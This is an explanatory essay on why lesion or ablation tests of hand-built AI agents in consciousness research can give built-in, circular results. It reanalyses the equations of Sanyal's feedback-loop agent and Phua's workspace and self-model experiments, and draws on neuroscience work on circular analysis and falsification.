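# Circularity in lesion tests of built agents, and what implementation checks and dissociations can answer

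## What is a lesion test in an artificial agent?

A lesion test is an experiment in which a researcher disables one component of a system, leaves the rest in place, and records what changes. The aim is to show that some behaviour depends on the component. The method comes from the study of brains, where a stroke or an operation may cause the lesion. In artificial intelligence, the researcher makes the lesion by changing a line of code or setting some numbers to zero. Machine-learning researchers usually call this an ablation.

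Some researchers now run lesion tests on small artificial agents they have built. They give the agent a mechanism they want to study, switch it off, and report that the behaviour it produces has declined. Critics reply that the decline was inevitable because the builder used that mechanism to produce the behaviour. The dispute has come up in research on AI consciousness, where researchers use lesion tests to support claims about what a mechanism does.

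### Lesions in brains and in programs

H.M. is one of the best-known lesion patients of the twentieth century. Surgeons had removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, and afterwards he had severe difficulty forming new memories. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied him, and the case led researchers to infer that the hippocampus plays a crucial part in acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses the case to illustrate the main strength of lesion studies, which is that they provide causal evidence. A region may be active whenever someone performs a task and still contribute nothing to it. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, explains that to show a cause, researchers have to interfere with the region and see whether behaviour changes. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*,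 the classical inference from a lesion is that the lesioned element is necessary for a function.

Brain lesions cannot always show that a region is necessary for a function. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* describes how damage in one place disrupts blood flow and signalling in connected regions that look intact, and how natural lesions often don't follow the borders of the structure being studied. The patient may also have had small, unnoticed strokes before the damage under study. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the further problem that brains adapt. If a symptom lasts only until surviving circuits take over, it is unclear whether the damaged region was ever necessary.

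Most of these problems disappear in a program. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, calls synthetic agents a "perfect model organism" because the experimenter can observe and manipulate every weight and activation. Phua could evaluate the same trained agent twice, once intact and once with a single module's output replaced by zeros, which no neurologist can do with a patient.

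One complication remains in software because the parts downstream of the lesion still need an input, and the experimenter has to decide what to send them. Zeros are a common choice. Other options are the component's average value, random noise, or the value the component would have taken on a different input.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one. It describes ablation with only three variables: an input, an output, and a switch that records whether the researcher has disabled a component. None of these variables represents what the component computes, so ablation can help determine whether a system uses a concept, but not how the system uses it.

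### When the experimenter also built the component

Suppose someone unscrews the bulb from a lamp, sees the room go dark, and reports that light depends on the bulb. The report is true but has very little value, because the lamp's maker put the bulb there to give light, and anyone who knew that could have written the report without touching the lamp.

Someone who has never seen electric light could learn something from the same lamp. If they took off the shade, the light would stay on. If they took out the bulb, the room would go dark. The first experimenter got the same result from removing the bulb, but already knew that the light depended on it.

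Neurologists studying H.M. had no wiring diagram that marked the hippocampus as the part for new memories, so the lesion was a way to find out what it did. The builder of an artificial agent has something closer to a wiring diagram, since the mechanism is written in the code, often by the same person who later removes it. The circularity objection is that a lesion result was guaranteed because the removed component implements the behaviour measured. Sanyal (2026) raises this objection, which he calls "a fair critique", against his own experiment in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, where he disabled a feedback loop that kept an internal signal going after a stimulus had ended.

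The strength of the circularity objection depends partly on how much of the agent its author wrote by hand. Sanyal's agents do not learn. He fixed every parameter in advance, and readers can inspect the equations of the feedback loop. Phua decided by hand which modules connect to which, but training set the weights inside them, as each agent learned to copy the actions of a program that had perfect knowledge of the task. Phua therefore knew before the experiment what a module could influence, but knew less about what its effect would be. In one training run, an agent had the module that was supposed to let it judge its own accuracy, but its judgements were no better than chance. Installing a component therefore does not guarantee the intended behaviour, at least when the agent is trained.

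### The parts of a testbed experiment

A testbed is a small artificial system whose author can inspect, alter and measure its mechanisms. Sanyal's testbed is an agent that navigates corridors and grids while avoiding hazards. It is deliberately small so that a reader can follow a signal through the whole program, which nobody can do with a large language model.

Researchers who build testbeds usually compare variants, which are versions of the agent with a component added or left out. Sanyal compares three: a baseline without the feedback loop, an agent with the loop, and an agent with the loop plus a simple stand-in for emotion. All three choose actions by the same procedure. Unlike the baseline, which never had the loop, a lesioned agent loses it partway through a run, after the loop has already affected the agent's state.

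A sham lesion is a control run that follows the lesion procedure but disables nothing. In animal research, the surgeon may open a control animal's skull but leave the brain alone, so that researchers can separate the effects of anaesthesia and surgery from those of the missing tissue. Sanyal lesioned the loop at the third time step of a run and compared the outcome with a sham run. In software, the code that performs a lesion can also have side effects, such as accidentally resetting a variable, and a sham that runs the same code can expose them.

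The experimenter records a marker, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property of interest. Sanyal's property of interest is a loop that sustains sensation, and his marker is the internal signal summed over the time steps after the stimulus ends. A marker can change for reasons unrelated to the property, so the test depends heavily on how well the marker tracks the property.

Experimenters also look for a dissociation, a pattern in which a manipulation changes one behaviour and leaves another unchanged. In an experiment by Phua, an agent moves through a small grid world, sees a noisy cue and reports which of two kinds it was. On half the trials it also rates its confidence in its answer. A module that Phua calls the self-model compresses the agent's internal state into a summary, and the confidence rating draws on that summary alone. Disabling the self-model barely changed accuracy,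 which averaged 88.5% before and 88.2% after across 20 separately trained agents. However, the confidence ratings stopped carrying any information about whether the answer was right. Phua measures this by the probability that the agent rates a correct answer above a wrong one, which fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level expected by chance. Using noise instead of zeros to disable the self-model had about the same effect. The result does depend on the agent's design, because Phua had the agent's actions bypass the self-model in this experiment so that a lesion there would not affect task performance.

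*Methods matter* also defines a stronger pattern, the double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A and spares B, while a lesion elsewhere impairs B and spares A. The second lesion helps rule out the possibility that B is just harder to impair than A. Phua calls the self-model result a double dissociation, but by this definition it is a single one. To make it double, some other lesion would have to impair the agent's answers while leaving its confidence ratings informative. Phua also lesioned the shared memory that the self-model monitors, but the ratings again fell to about chance (0.49).

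### Why the question arises in research on AI consciousness

Several scientific theories of consciousness propose a mechanism that a programmer can build, at least in outline. In recurrent processing theory, the mechanism is feedback within perception. In global workspace theory, it is a limited-capacity store that broadcasts its contents to many specialised modules. In higher-order theories, it is a system's monitoring of its own states. Phua's shared memory and self-model are attempts to build the last two mechanisms.

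Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned such theories into a list of fourteen indicator properties, each necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory. Their working hypothesis was that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute. On this approach, a system with more of the properties is a likelier candidate for consciousness. How much likelier depends on how closely its functions resemble those in the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how confident one is in the working hypothesis. They preferred this approach to behavioural tests because developers can train an AI system to mimic human behaviour even if it works very differently from a human.

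Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, again treat an indicator as a feature, derived from a theory of consciousness, that may raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious but settles nothing by itself. According to Sanyal, the 2025 article also warns that AI systems can produce the right behaviour by alien mechanisms, and that "minimal" implementations can game a test by satisfying the wording of an indicator and little else. The first indicator in the 2023 list, algorithmic recurrence in the modules that process input, illustrates this risk because existing systems clearly already had it.

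A behavioural sign of consciousness needs checking against known cases, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, notes that there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI to check against. Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence, so testbed authors add two other kinds. They make the architecture available for inspection, so that readers can see whether the mechanism is there, and they lesion the mechanism to test whether it does anything. Phua complains that earlier projects often skipped the second step, for example by calling a simple feedback loop "recurrent processing" without establishing that the system needed it.

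A lesion can repair only part of that fault. If removing the loop changes the marker, the label is no longer attached to an idle part. But the lesion doesn't show whether the loop deserves the label, which depends on how closely the loop resembles what the theory describes. Sanyal treats recurrent processing as a design signpost and concedes that his loop is not a neural model of the theory, learns nothing and runs in toy environments. No lesion in a grid-world agent gives direct evidence about whether the theory is true of consciousness.

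Phua and Sanyal both claim that particular behaviours in their agents depend on particular components. Phua flatly denies having built a conscious agent and describes the agents as "reference implementations" of theories. Sanyal writes that he neither claims consciousness for any of his variants nor counts their behaviour as evidence of it.

Phua argues that this more modest claim should still interest students of consciousness, because a mechanism that fails to produce its predicted effects even in a simplified agent is unlikely to explain the biological phenomenon. This reasoning seems sound, but it applies only if the mechanism could have failed, and an author who wires the effect in by hand may have ruled out failure.

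## What happened when one small agent's feedback loop was removed?

Sanyal set his agent's parameters by hand and published its equations, so readers can work out much of the lesion result on paper before they look at the data.

### A network of requests and confirmations

A Request Confirmation Network (ReCoN) is a type of program that Joscha Bach and Priska Herger described in 2015 for carrying out routines that combine sensing and acting. Sanyal's version has script, sensor and actuator nodes. Each script node represents a routine and is in one of five states (inactive, requested, active, confirmed or failed). Sensor nodes represent inputs, actuator nodes represent movements, and each holds a continuous activation value. Script nodes send requests to the nodes below them, and confirmation travels back up when an activation passes a threshold. The original design also allows for learning,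 which Sanyal left out.

The lesion experiment concerns one sensor in this network, $N^s$. Its value, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the agent registers a stimulus, which Sanyal calls sensory salience.

### Humphrey's self-sustaining loop

The second half of the agent's name comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who proposed in *Sentience* (2023) that sensation evolved from reflexes. In his account, an early animal responds to a stimulus by approaching or withdrawing. Control of the reflex later moves to a central cluster of nerve cells, which keeps a copy of the command it sends out, called an efference copy. The animal can use this copy to monitor its own response and so sense what the stimulus means. When acting on the command stops being useful, the command goes to an internal map of the body instead of the muscles. Sensory input and the command can then feed each other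 in a loop, which may settle into a repeating pattern. Humphrey calls this pattern an ipsundrum and believes that sentience emerges with it.

Sanyal treats this history as "a design scaffold rather than a biological claim" and builds it in four stages. Stage A is a simple reflex that links $N^s$ to a motor command. Stage B adds a sensor, $N^e$, that holds a smoothed efference copy of the command. Stage C adds the feedback loop and repeats the perception script a fixed number of times. In stage D, the script repeats as long as $N^e$ stays above a threshold.

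The baseline variant, which Sanyal calls ReCoN, stops at stage B. The Ipsundrum variant goes on to stage D, so it also has the loop and the rule that keeps the perception script repeating. The lesion isolates the loop better than comparing the two variants does, because it targets the loop's feedback and integration and leaves the rule in place.

The stand-in for emotion in Ipsundrum+affect is loosely based on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's work. Its core is a "body budget", a single number that harmful stimuli deplete and pleasant ones replenish. The agent uses the budget to compute valence, which measures how close the budget is to its target, and arousal, which measures the size of the current demand and of the errors in predicting the budget. These quantities influence the agent's choice of actions and can also change the strength of the feedback loop.

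### The equations of the loop

At each time step $t$, the program first adds up everything that drives the sensor:

$$\text{drive}_t = I_t + \pi_t E_{t-1} + b + \epsilon_t \qquad (1)$$

$I_t$ is the evidence from the agent's senses, a number between −1 and 1 that combines touch, smell and vision. Positive values indicate something harmful and negative values something pleasant. $E_{t-1}$ is the signal the loop fed back from the previous step, and $\pi_t$, the precision, is the weight the agent gives that signal. The bias $b$ is a constant of 0.5, which Sanyal added so that both positive and negative evidence would fit on a sensor that runs from 0 to 1. $\epsilon_t$ is random noise, which he set to zero in his main runs.

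The sensor then takes the value

$$N^s_t = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(F(\text{drive}_t)\big) \qquad (2)$$

where $F$ is a response function, either linear or S-shaped, and clip means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1.

An integrator, $X_t$, blends the new sensor value with its own previous value:

$$X_t = d\,X_{t-1} + (1-d)\,N^s_t \qquad (3)$$

The constant $d$ sets how much of its old value the integrator keeps at each step. If $d$ is 0.9, for example, the new value is nine-tenths the old value and one-tenth the new sensor reading. If $d$ is zero, the integrator copies the sensor.

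Three more equations turn the integrator's value into feedback:

$$M_t = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(h\,X_t) \qquad (4)$$

$$N^e_t = d_e\,N^e_{t-1} + (1-d_e)\,M_t \qquad (5)$$

$$E_t = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(g_{\text{eff}}\,M_t) \qquad (6)$$

$M_t$ is the internal command, and $h$ sets how strongly the integrator drives it. $N^e_t$ is the efference copy, and $d_e$ sets how slowly it changes. $E_t$ is the signal that returns to the sensor on the next step, and $g_{\text{eff}}$ is the feedback gain, which the affect layer can adjust. The efference copy helps control how long the perception script repeats, but it does not appear in the sensor equation.

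Sanyal also has the agent report a measure of how strongly its state carries over from one step to the next:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = d + (1-d)\,(g_{\text{eff}}\,h\,\pi_t) \qquad (7)$$

The first term, $d$, is passive carry-over, the share of the old value that would remain without feedback. The second term is the share that the loop restores. The product in its brackets, $k = \pi_t\, g_{\text{eff}}\, h$, is the loop gain, the fraction of a signal that the loop returns to its own input on each pass.

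When $F$ is linear and no value reaches the limits of 0 or 1, substituting the equations into one another shows where this measure comes from:

$$X_t = \alpha_{\text{eff}}\,X_{t-1} + (1-d)(I_t + b)$$

$\alpha_{\text{eff}}$ is the fraction of the integrator's previous value that carries over to the next step. If $k$ is below 1, $\alpha_{\text{eff}}$ is also below 1, and the effect of any brief stimulus eventually fades.

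### The lesion and its result

Sanyal lesioned the loop at step 3 by disabling both feedback and integration, which means setting $E_{t-1}$, $\pi_t$ and $d$ to zero in the equations. He then summed $N^s$ over a fixed window of 150 steps to get the area under the signal's curve, and compared it with the area from a sham run.

The lesion reduced the area by 19.12 (20.3%) in Ipsundrum and by 27.62 (27.9%) in Ipsundrum+affect. In ReCoN, the change was about zero. Sanyal attributes the persistence of $N^s$ to the feedback and integration that he removed. In his abstract, he reports only the larger reduction, from the variant with affect, and he did the same in the version published in May 2026.

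ReCoN has no loop for the lesion to act on, so its signal could not change if the code was working properly. A change would have revealed a programming error.

### How much of the drop follows from the equations

The size of the drop in the other two variants is also largely predictable. The calculation below uses Sanyal's published equations and figures but is not his. It assumes that $F$ is linear, that no value reaches the limits of 0 or 1, and that no stimulus is present.

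This example ignores the integrator and assumes that the loop returns a fifth of the signal on each pass. The bias alone puts the sensor at 0.5. The loop adds a fifth of that, 0.1, so the next value is 0.6. A fifth of 0.6 is 0.12, which added to the bias gives 0.62. The next value is 0.624, and the signal soon settles at 0.625. Without the loop, the signal falls back to 0.5, a drop of 0.125, which is exactly a fifth of 0.625.

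The same holds for any loop gain below 1. Once the signal has settled, it equals the bias plus the returned fraction of itself:

$$N^s = b + k\,N^s, \quad\text{so}\quad N^s = \frac{b}{1-k}$$

Without the loop, $N^s = b$. The fractional drop is therefore

$$\frac{b/(1-k) - b}{b/(1-k)} = k$$

Anyone who knew the loop gain could have predicted the percentage before running the agent.

The integrator slows the signal's approach to its resting level, but that level is the same for any $d$ below 1. Although Sanyal disabled feedback and integration together, on this account feedback explains almost the whole drop. His code can disable the two separately, so this prediction can be tested by disabling integration alone, which should barely change the area.

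The reported figures can be used to check the calculation, which predicts a lesioned area of 75 (150 steps times 0.5). If the percentages are shares of the area in the sham run, a drop of 19.12, or 20.3%, implies an intact area of about 94.2 and a lesioned area of about 75.1. This agreement supports the simple account, because the figures could have implied a quite different lesioned area if that account were wrong.

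| Variant | Reported drop | Implied intact area | Implied lesioned area | Lesioned average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoN | about 0 | – | – | – |
| Ipsundrum | 19.12 (20.3%) | 94.2 | 75.1 | 0.50 |
| Ipsundrum+affect | 27.62 (27.9%) | 99.0 | 71.4 | 0.48 |

The match also suggests that Sanyal used the linear response in these runs. The logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve, would have turned a drive of 0.5 into about 0.62 and given a lesioned area of about 93.

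The calculation still needs checking against the values in the code. Sanyal's public repository, xcellect/recips, has a script that regenerates the lesion data and a table of parameters that the paper refers to. If the account is right, multiplying precision, feedback gain and $h$ for Ipsundrum should give about 0.203. A higher product would not necessarily refute it, because the code includes optional fatigue and normalisation terms that weaken strong feedback. With those terms on, the drop would reflect the loop's effective strength and could be smaller than the product.

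### The affect variant falls below the floor

The lesioned area for Ipsundrum+affect is about 71.4, and rounding in the reported percentage is too small to explain why it is below 75. With the loop disabled and noise at zero, the drive consists only of the bias and the sensory evidence. Affect can change the loop's strength, but that makes no difference once the feedback is gone.

Negative sensory evidence probably explains the shortfall. Sanyal replaces negative values of $I_t$ with zero in the variants without affect, so a pleasant stimulus cannot push $N^s$ below its bias, but keeps them in the variants with affect. An average input of about −0.024 per step would account for the shortfall. Sanyal does not specify what stimuli the agents received in this assay, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Fatigue or normalisation could also lower the signal, but they would probably have lowered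 it in Ipsundrum too, where the lesioned area is almost exactly 75.

A steady negative input would not change the predicted percentage drop. The intact signal would settle at $(b+I)/(1-k)$ and the lesioned signal at $b+I$, so the fractional drop would still equal $k$. On that reading, the loop gain is about 0.28 in the affect variant, compared with 0.20 in Ipsundrum. Sanyal's design optionally lets the affect layer strengthen the loop, which could explain the difference. The larger drop he quotes in the abstract may therefore reflect only a higher loop-strength setting, rather than any other effect of emotion.

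### A raised level or a lingering trace?

Persistence means activity in an internal signal that a stimulus causes and that continues after the stimulus has ended. A bell that keeps ringing after someone strikes it has persistence, but a refrigerator that hums before and after someone knocks on its door does not, because the knock didn't cause the hum. The area lost in the lesion result could have come from a trace of an earlier stimulus, which would be persistence, or from a background level that would have been there anyway.

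The calculation above assumed no stimulus, yet it produced a drop of the reported size. The loop raises the sensor's resting level from 0.5 to about 0.63, and over 150 steps this difference adds up to about 19. An agent that had never met a hazard would show the same drop in area when the experimenter cut its loop.

A brief stimulus early in the run could have contributed only a little to the reported drop in area. The lesioned area of 75 in Ipsundrum implies almost no sensory input during the window, so any stimulus must have come in the first few steps, before the lesion. If it held the sensor at its maximum of 1 for four steps, then with a loop gain of 0.203, the trace it left would add less than 0.4 to the area, or about 2% of the drop. The rest would come from the higher resting level.

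Sanyal's second measure of persistence comes much closer to measuring a trace. In what he calls the pain-tail assay, he forces the agent into contact with a hazard for one step, removes the hazard, returns the agent to a safe cell and holds its state fixed. He then measures the area of $N^s$ above a baseline. That area was about 0.24 for Ipsundrum, 0.15 for Ipsundrum+affect and zero for ReCoN.

The baseline for this measure must already include most of the loop's effect on the resting level. If the baseline had been 0.5, the raised level alone would have added about 25 to the area over the assay's 200 steps. The areas of 0.24 and 0.15 are therefore better estimates of a hazard's lasting effect, and the drops in the lesion assay are about 80 and 180 times as large. The two assays differ in stimuli and window length, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

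Sanyal first considered reporting the signal's half-life, the time it takes to fall halfway back from its peak, but it was zero in every variant. Under the model's equations, the loop can return at most a fraction $k$ of the extra signal on the step after a one-step stimulus, so with a gain of 0.2 at least 80% of the extra signal disappears immediately.

Even the small areas in the pain-tail assay do not fit the simple equations perfectly. For a single step at the sensor's maximum, the equations predict a trace of at most about 0.09 in Ipsundrum and 0.13 in Ipsundrum+affect. Sanyal reports a larger trace for both, with the larger one in Ipsundrum, which seems to have the weaker loop. Smells or sights left over from the hazard are an unlikely cause, because they should have raised ReCoN's signal as well. A slightly low baseline is more plausible. If Ipsundrum's baseline were 0.0007 below the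 true resting level, the error would add the unexplained 0.15 over 200 steps. Some of the reported persistence may therefore be an artefact of how he set the baseline.

A defender of Humphrey's theory could reply that the theory calls for a raised level. Sanyal writes that the loop is meant to "thicken" sensation as well as sustain it, and making a signal about 25% stronger could count as thickening. But during the lesion window, the signal the loop strengthened was mostly the bias, a constant that Sanyal added to fit positive and negative evidence on one scale and that carries no information about the world. With a scale that needed no bias, Ipsundrum's resting level would have been zero with or without the loop, and the lesion could have removed only the trace.

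The loop cannot sustain a signal on its own, because its gain is about 0.2 and each pass returns only about a fifth of what went in. The constant bias maintains the signal, and the loop adds to it. If the gain were above 1, a small disturbance would grow until the signal reached its upper limit, and the signal could then stay high after the disturbance had gone. That would be closer to the self-sustaining pattern Humphrey describes, although a signal stuck at its maximum would make a poor sensor.

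Holding the feedback at its usual resting value, instead of setting it to zero, could have separated the effect of the trace from that of the resting level. The sensor would stay at about 0.63, but the loop could no longer pass on any trace of a stimulus. If the calculation is right, the area would then fall by less than 0.4 instead of by 19. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) used a related control in an extension of the same agent, sending a different pathway a wrong signal instead of none.

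### Sanyal's concession and his reply

Sanyal concedes the circularity objection, writing that the lesion reduces persistence "partly because persistence is *implemented* by recurrence" (the feedback loop). "Partly" looks too weak for the drop in area, because the loop's gain almost completely determines the percentage drop, and most of the lost area was never a response to a stimulus.

In the first part of his reply, he describes the lesion as mainly a check on the implementation and on what causes the signal, meant to show that the persistence is not an accidental by-product of something else in the program. The figures support a version of this claim. In Ipsundrum, the lesioned signal falls almost exactly to the level that the equations predict for an agent with no feedback, which suggests that the code contains a working loop and that the lesion removes all of it. The figures give much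 less support for calling the lost signal persistence.

Sanyal argues that comparing the variants provides more important evidence. Ipsundrum has the loop but does not show the stable preference for a scenic route or the repeated looking around that he observed in Ipsundrum+affect. He concludes that persistence does not automatically produce those behaviours, which depend on how the agent uses its internal variables to choose actions.

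## In what ways can a lesion result be circular?

Critics who call a lesion result circular may mean different faults. The researcher may have computed the marker from the part they removed. The part may be the only route from the stimulus to the behaviour. Training may have tuned the part to score well on the marker. The researcher may have chosen the part because it seemed to drive the behaviour in the data they later used to test it. Or the researcher may have taken both the mechanism and the marker from the same theory. These faults need different remedies. Collecting more data, for example, helps only when the researcher chose and tested the part on the same data.

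Phua's three experiments illustrate all of these faults except using the test data to choose which part to lesion. They also produced several results that nobody could have inferred from the wiring.

### The marker reads the removed part

According to global workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when activity in the workspace suddenly surges, an event called ignition. Phua's workspace is a shared memory with four slots, and the marker for ignition is the steepest jump in the slots' total activity. When Phua disabled all four slots, the marker fell to zero. Phua concludes that ignition "is not merely correlated with workspace activity but depends on it". But activity that is always zero cannot jump, so the definition of the marker guaranteed this result.

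A researcher can check for this fault by putting the lesioned value into the marker's formula. If that calculation gives the lesion's result, it is a built-in result, meaning one that a reader could derive from the system's wiring or equations without running the experiment.

Built-in results can be harder to spot when the formula is more complicated. Phua also computes a "global broadcast index", meant to measure how widely the slots share information. For each slot $i$, the calculation is

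$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}^2$$

where $s_{ij}$ is slot $j$'s share of slot $i$'s total similarity to the other slots. The index is the average of $P_i$ over slots and time. It was 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two, which Phua interprets as a loss of sharing.

The formula alone seems to explain both numbers, although Phua does not make this calculation. With four equally similar slots, each slot has three partners, each with a share of one third, so $P_i = 1 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.67$, the maximum when all similarities are positive. With two slots, each has one partner with a share of 1, so $P_i = 0$ however much information the slots have in common. This assumes that the average covers only the active slots, which the reported 0.03 suggests.

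The confidence ratings in Phua's first experiment have the same problem. They depend only on the self-model's summary, so when Phua replaced the summary with zeros, the agent gave nearly the same rating on every trial, about 0.54. The marker is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. If all the ratings are equal, every comparison is a tie and the score is 0.50 by definition, which is exactly what all 20 agents scored.

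Phua takes the similar scores with noise or shuffled summaries as evidence that the information in the self-model matters, not just the presence of an active pathway. This is true, but it also follows from how the agent was wired. The ratings had no other source of information, so any replacement unrelated to the trial would give an average score of 0.50.

The agent's design also guaranteed the other half of the dissociation. Accuracy held steady because the agent's actions bypassed the self-model, so the lesion could not affect them. The 0.3-point drop in accuracy probably reflects random differences between the two evaluations. The intact score of 0.92 is the only part of the result that one could not have predicted from Phua's wiring diagram.

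Sanyal's lesion has a milder version of this fault, because the feedback he removed is one of the terms that determine the signal he measured.

### The removed part is the only route

A result can be built in even when the marker's formula doesn't refer to the lesioned part. In Phua's second experiment, the agent sees two brief cues, a colour and a type of object. It has to remember both while it moves around an empty room, then report each when a signal appears. An episode succeeds only if both reports are correct. Phua sent the cues only through the workspace and hid them from the agent's ordinary memory. Agents with all four slots succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, and with the workspace shut off they succeeded in none.

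The marker here is ordinary behaviour, but the agent couldn't report cues that never reached it. This fault shows up in a wiring diagram. If deleting the lesioned part leaves no path from the stimulus to the response, the agent cannot do the task. Phua's own audit of the connections found no path around the workspace.

The wiring guaranteed only that the agents would do no better than chance. With seven possible actions at each report, random guessing would get both reports right about 2% of the time, or in about 13 of the 640 test episodes, but the agents never got both right. Without the cues, they may have given fixed responses that were wrong for at least one of the reports.

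The same wiring explains why the workspace agent outperformed two baselines, one with no memory and one with an ordinary recurrent memory. It chose the right action on 90.7% of steps, compared with 16.1% and 15.2% for the baselines. Phua calls the comparison "decisive" but acknowledges that both baselines were effectively guessing, because neither had a workspace through which to receive the cues.

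A fairer comparison would give the cues to an agent with ordinary memory. Phua did something close to this in a pilot for the third experiment, where five agents with a recurrent memory and a self-model but no workspace averaged about 80% accuracy on their reports. The claim that the workspace is necessary for access to information therefore holds for the routing Phua chose, but an agent can do much of the task without a workspace.

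### Training on the marker

Phua trained the agent's confidence ratings directly, using an additional objective that rewarded the agent for predicting whether its next report would be correct. The marker then measured how well the agent's confidence predicted whether its reports were correct, which is nearly what the agent had been trained to do.

This kind of circularity affects the score before the lesion. The lesioned score would have been 0.50 whatever the agent had learned, but the training raised the intact score and so enlarged the drop. Training does not guarantee success the way wiring can, as Phua found when one agent's ratings stayed at chance. Even so, if the researcher trained a self-model to produce self-knowledge, a high intact score is weak evidence that a self-model tends to produce it.

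A researcher can detect the problem by comparing the training objective with the marker's formula. If they match, the researcher can then retrain the agent without that objective and see how much of the intact score remains. Phua leaves open whether agents could learn to give informative confidence ratings from reward alone, without labels that mark each answer as right or wrong.

Phua addresses a related worry, that the self-model might have learned to predict the behaviour of the program the agents copied. The training labels depended on whether the agent's own intended answer was correct, so the self-model had to learn about the agent's mistakes. This is a good answer to that worry, but the training objective still matches the marker.

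The overlap also weakens one of Phua's controls. The self-model predicted correctness about 5 percentage points better than principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of compressing data. Phua infers that the self-model had learned which information matters for confidence. But an advantage of this size is unsurprising, because the self-model was trained on whether answers were right, while PCA keeps whatever varies most in the data and doesn't use correctness.

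### Choosing a part and testing it on the same data

Neuroscientists usually mean something narrower by circularity. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes the problem, using brain scans as its main example. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently between conditions, then tested whether activity in them revealed which kind of object a volunteer had seen and which judgement they were making. Accuracy was above 90% for both.

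They then fed random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. The error was selecting the voxels with all the data, including the data reserved for the test. Some voxels were selected because of chance patterns, and the same patterns then raised accuracy on the test. When the researchers selected voxels with separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, the apparent information about the judgement disappeared. Accuracy for the kind of object dropped to about 75% but remained significant.

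Kriegeskorte and colleagues call an analysis completely circular when its assumptions alone determine the result. More often, the result still reflects the data but is distorted. In a simulation where a brain region responded equally to two conditions, selecting voxels and testing them on the same data produced a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs, when a sound test would have produced about 5. They also examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of them. They did not conclude that all those papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or left the main claim unaffected.

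The same thing can happen in a lesion study of a trained network. Suppose a researcher disables each of a thousand units in turn, picks the ten that caused the most damage when disabled, and reports the average damage from those ten. Some of them will have been picked partly because the agent happened to perform badly on the trials when they were disabled. Repeating the ten lesions on fresh trials would reveal the problem, since the average damage would shrink.

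Sorting agents by their starting scores can mislead in a similar way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who divide neurons by their activity before a manipulation and then find that the quieter ones have become more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance at the first measurement, so their activity would probably have risen anyway. Likewise, if a researcher looks only at the agents that scored highest before a lesion, part of the drop in their scores may be a return to their usual level.

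Neither Phua nor Sanyal made this mistake, because both chose which component to remove based on the agent's design, not its test results. New data would not fix their built-in results, though. Phua's score would still be 0.50 however many new trials were run with the self-model's output set to zero.

A broader use of "circular" comes closer to the problem with testbeds. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, criticises studies whose circular reasoning presents existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. Rubinov recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing whether a proposed discovery goes beyond it. In a testbed, existing knowledge includes the wiring and the equations, so the benchmark is whatever they imply. For Sanyal's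 loop, the benchmark would be the drop his loop gain predicts, and only a departure from that figure would be a new finding.

### One theory supplies both the mechanism and the marker

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, ask when an experiment can count against a theory of consciousness. Researchers cannot observe another creature's experience directly. Suppose a theory uses a brain scan to predict that a volunteer is seeing a cat. The researchers need another way to find out what the volunteer is seeing, and they usually ask. If the volunteer reports a dog, either the theory is wrong or the researchers were wrong to trust the report. Testing a theory therefore takes internal data, such as the scan, to predict the experience, and reports or behaviour to infer it.

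Kleiner and Hoel argue that the relation between the two kinds of data creates a dilemma. If the data are independent, engineers could change a system's internal workings without changing its reports. For example, they could replace a network that has feedback loops with one that has none but gives the same outputs. A theory that ties consciousness to feedback would then make different predictions for two systems with identical reports, and at least one prediction would conflict with the reports. Kleiner and Hoel prove that under full independence, either every inference from reports is mistaken or the theory is already false.

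The opposite case is strict dependence, where the reports fix the internal data used for the prediction. They write this as

$$o_i = f(o_r)$$

where $o_i$ is the data behind the prediction, $o_r$ is the data behind the inference, and $f$ is any fixed rule. Behaviourism is their simplest example. If being conscious just means behaving as if conscious, the prediction and the inference use the same data and cannot disagree. Someone who knew only which reports the experiment could collect would already know whether the theory would survive. Kleiner and Hoel think that some versions of global workspace theory arguably have the same problem, because they equate consciousness with the information available for report.

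Kleiner and Hoel write about theories of conscious experience, and neither Phua nor Sanyal claims to have created conscious experience. But a testbed can reproduce the dependence on a smaller scale. In the second experiment, Phua took both the workspace and the idea of looking for ignition in it from global workspace theory. The workspace and ignition disappeared together, but someone who rejects the theory would have expected that too. A good test is to ask what a critic of the theory would have predicted, because a result that critics and supporters both expect cannot favour the theory.

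Kleiner and Hoel contrast consciousness with temperature. A physicist can predict the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules and then check the prediction with a thermometer. The theory connects two quantities, and the physicist can measure each separately. For consciousness, the physical system produces both the internal data and the reports, and researchers have no equivalent of a thermometer, even in a testbed.

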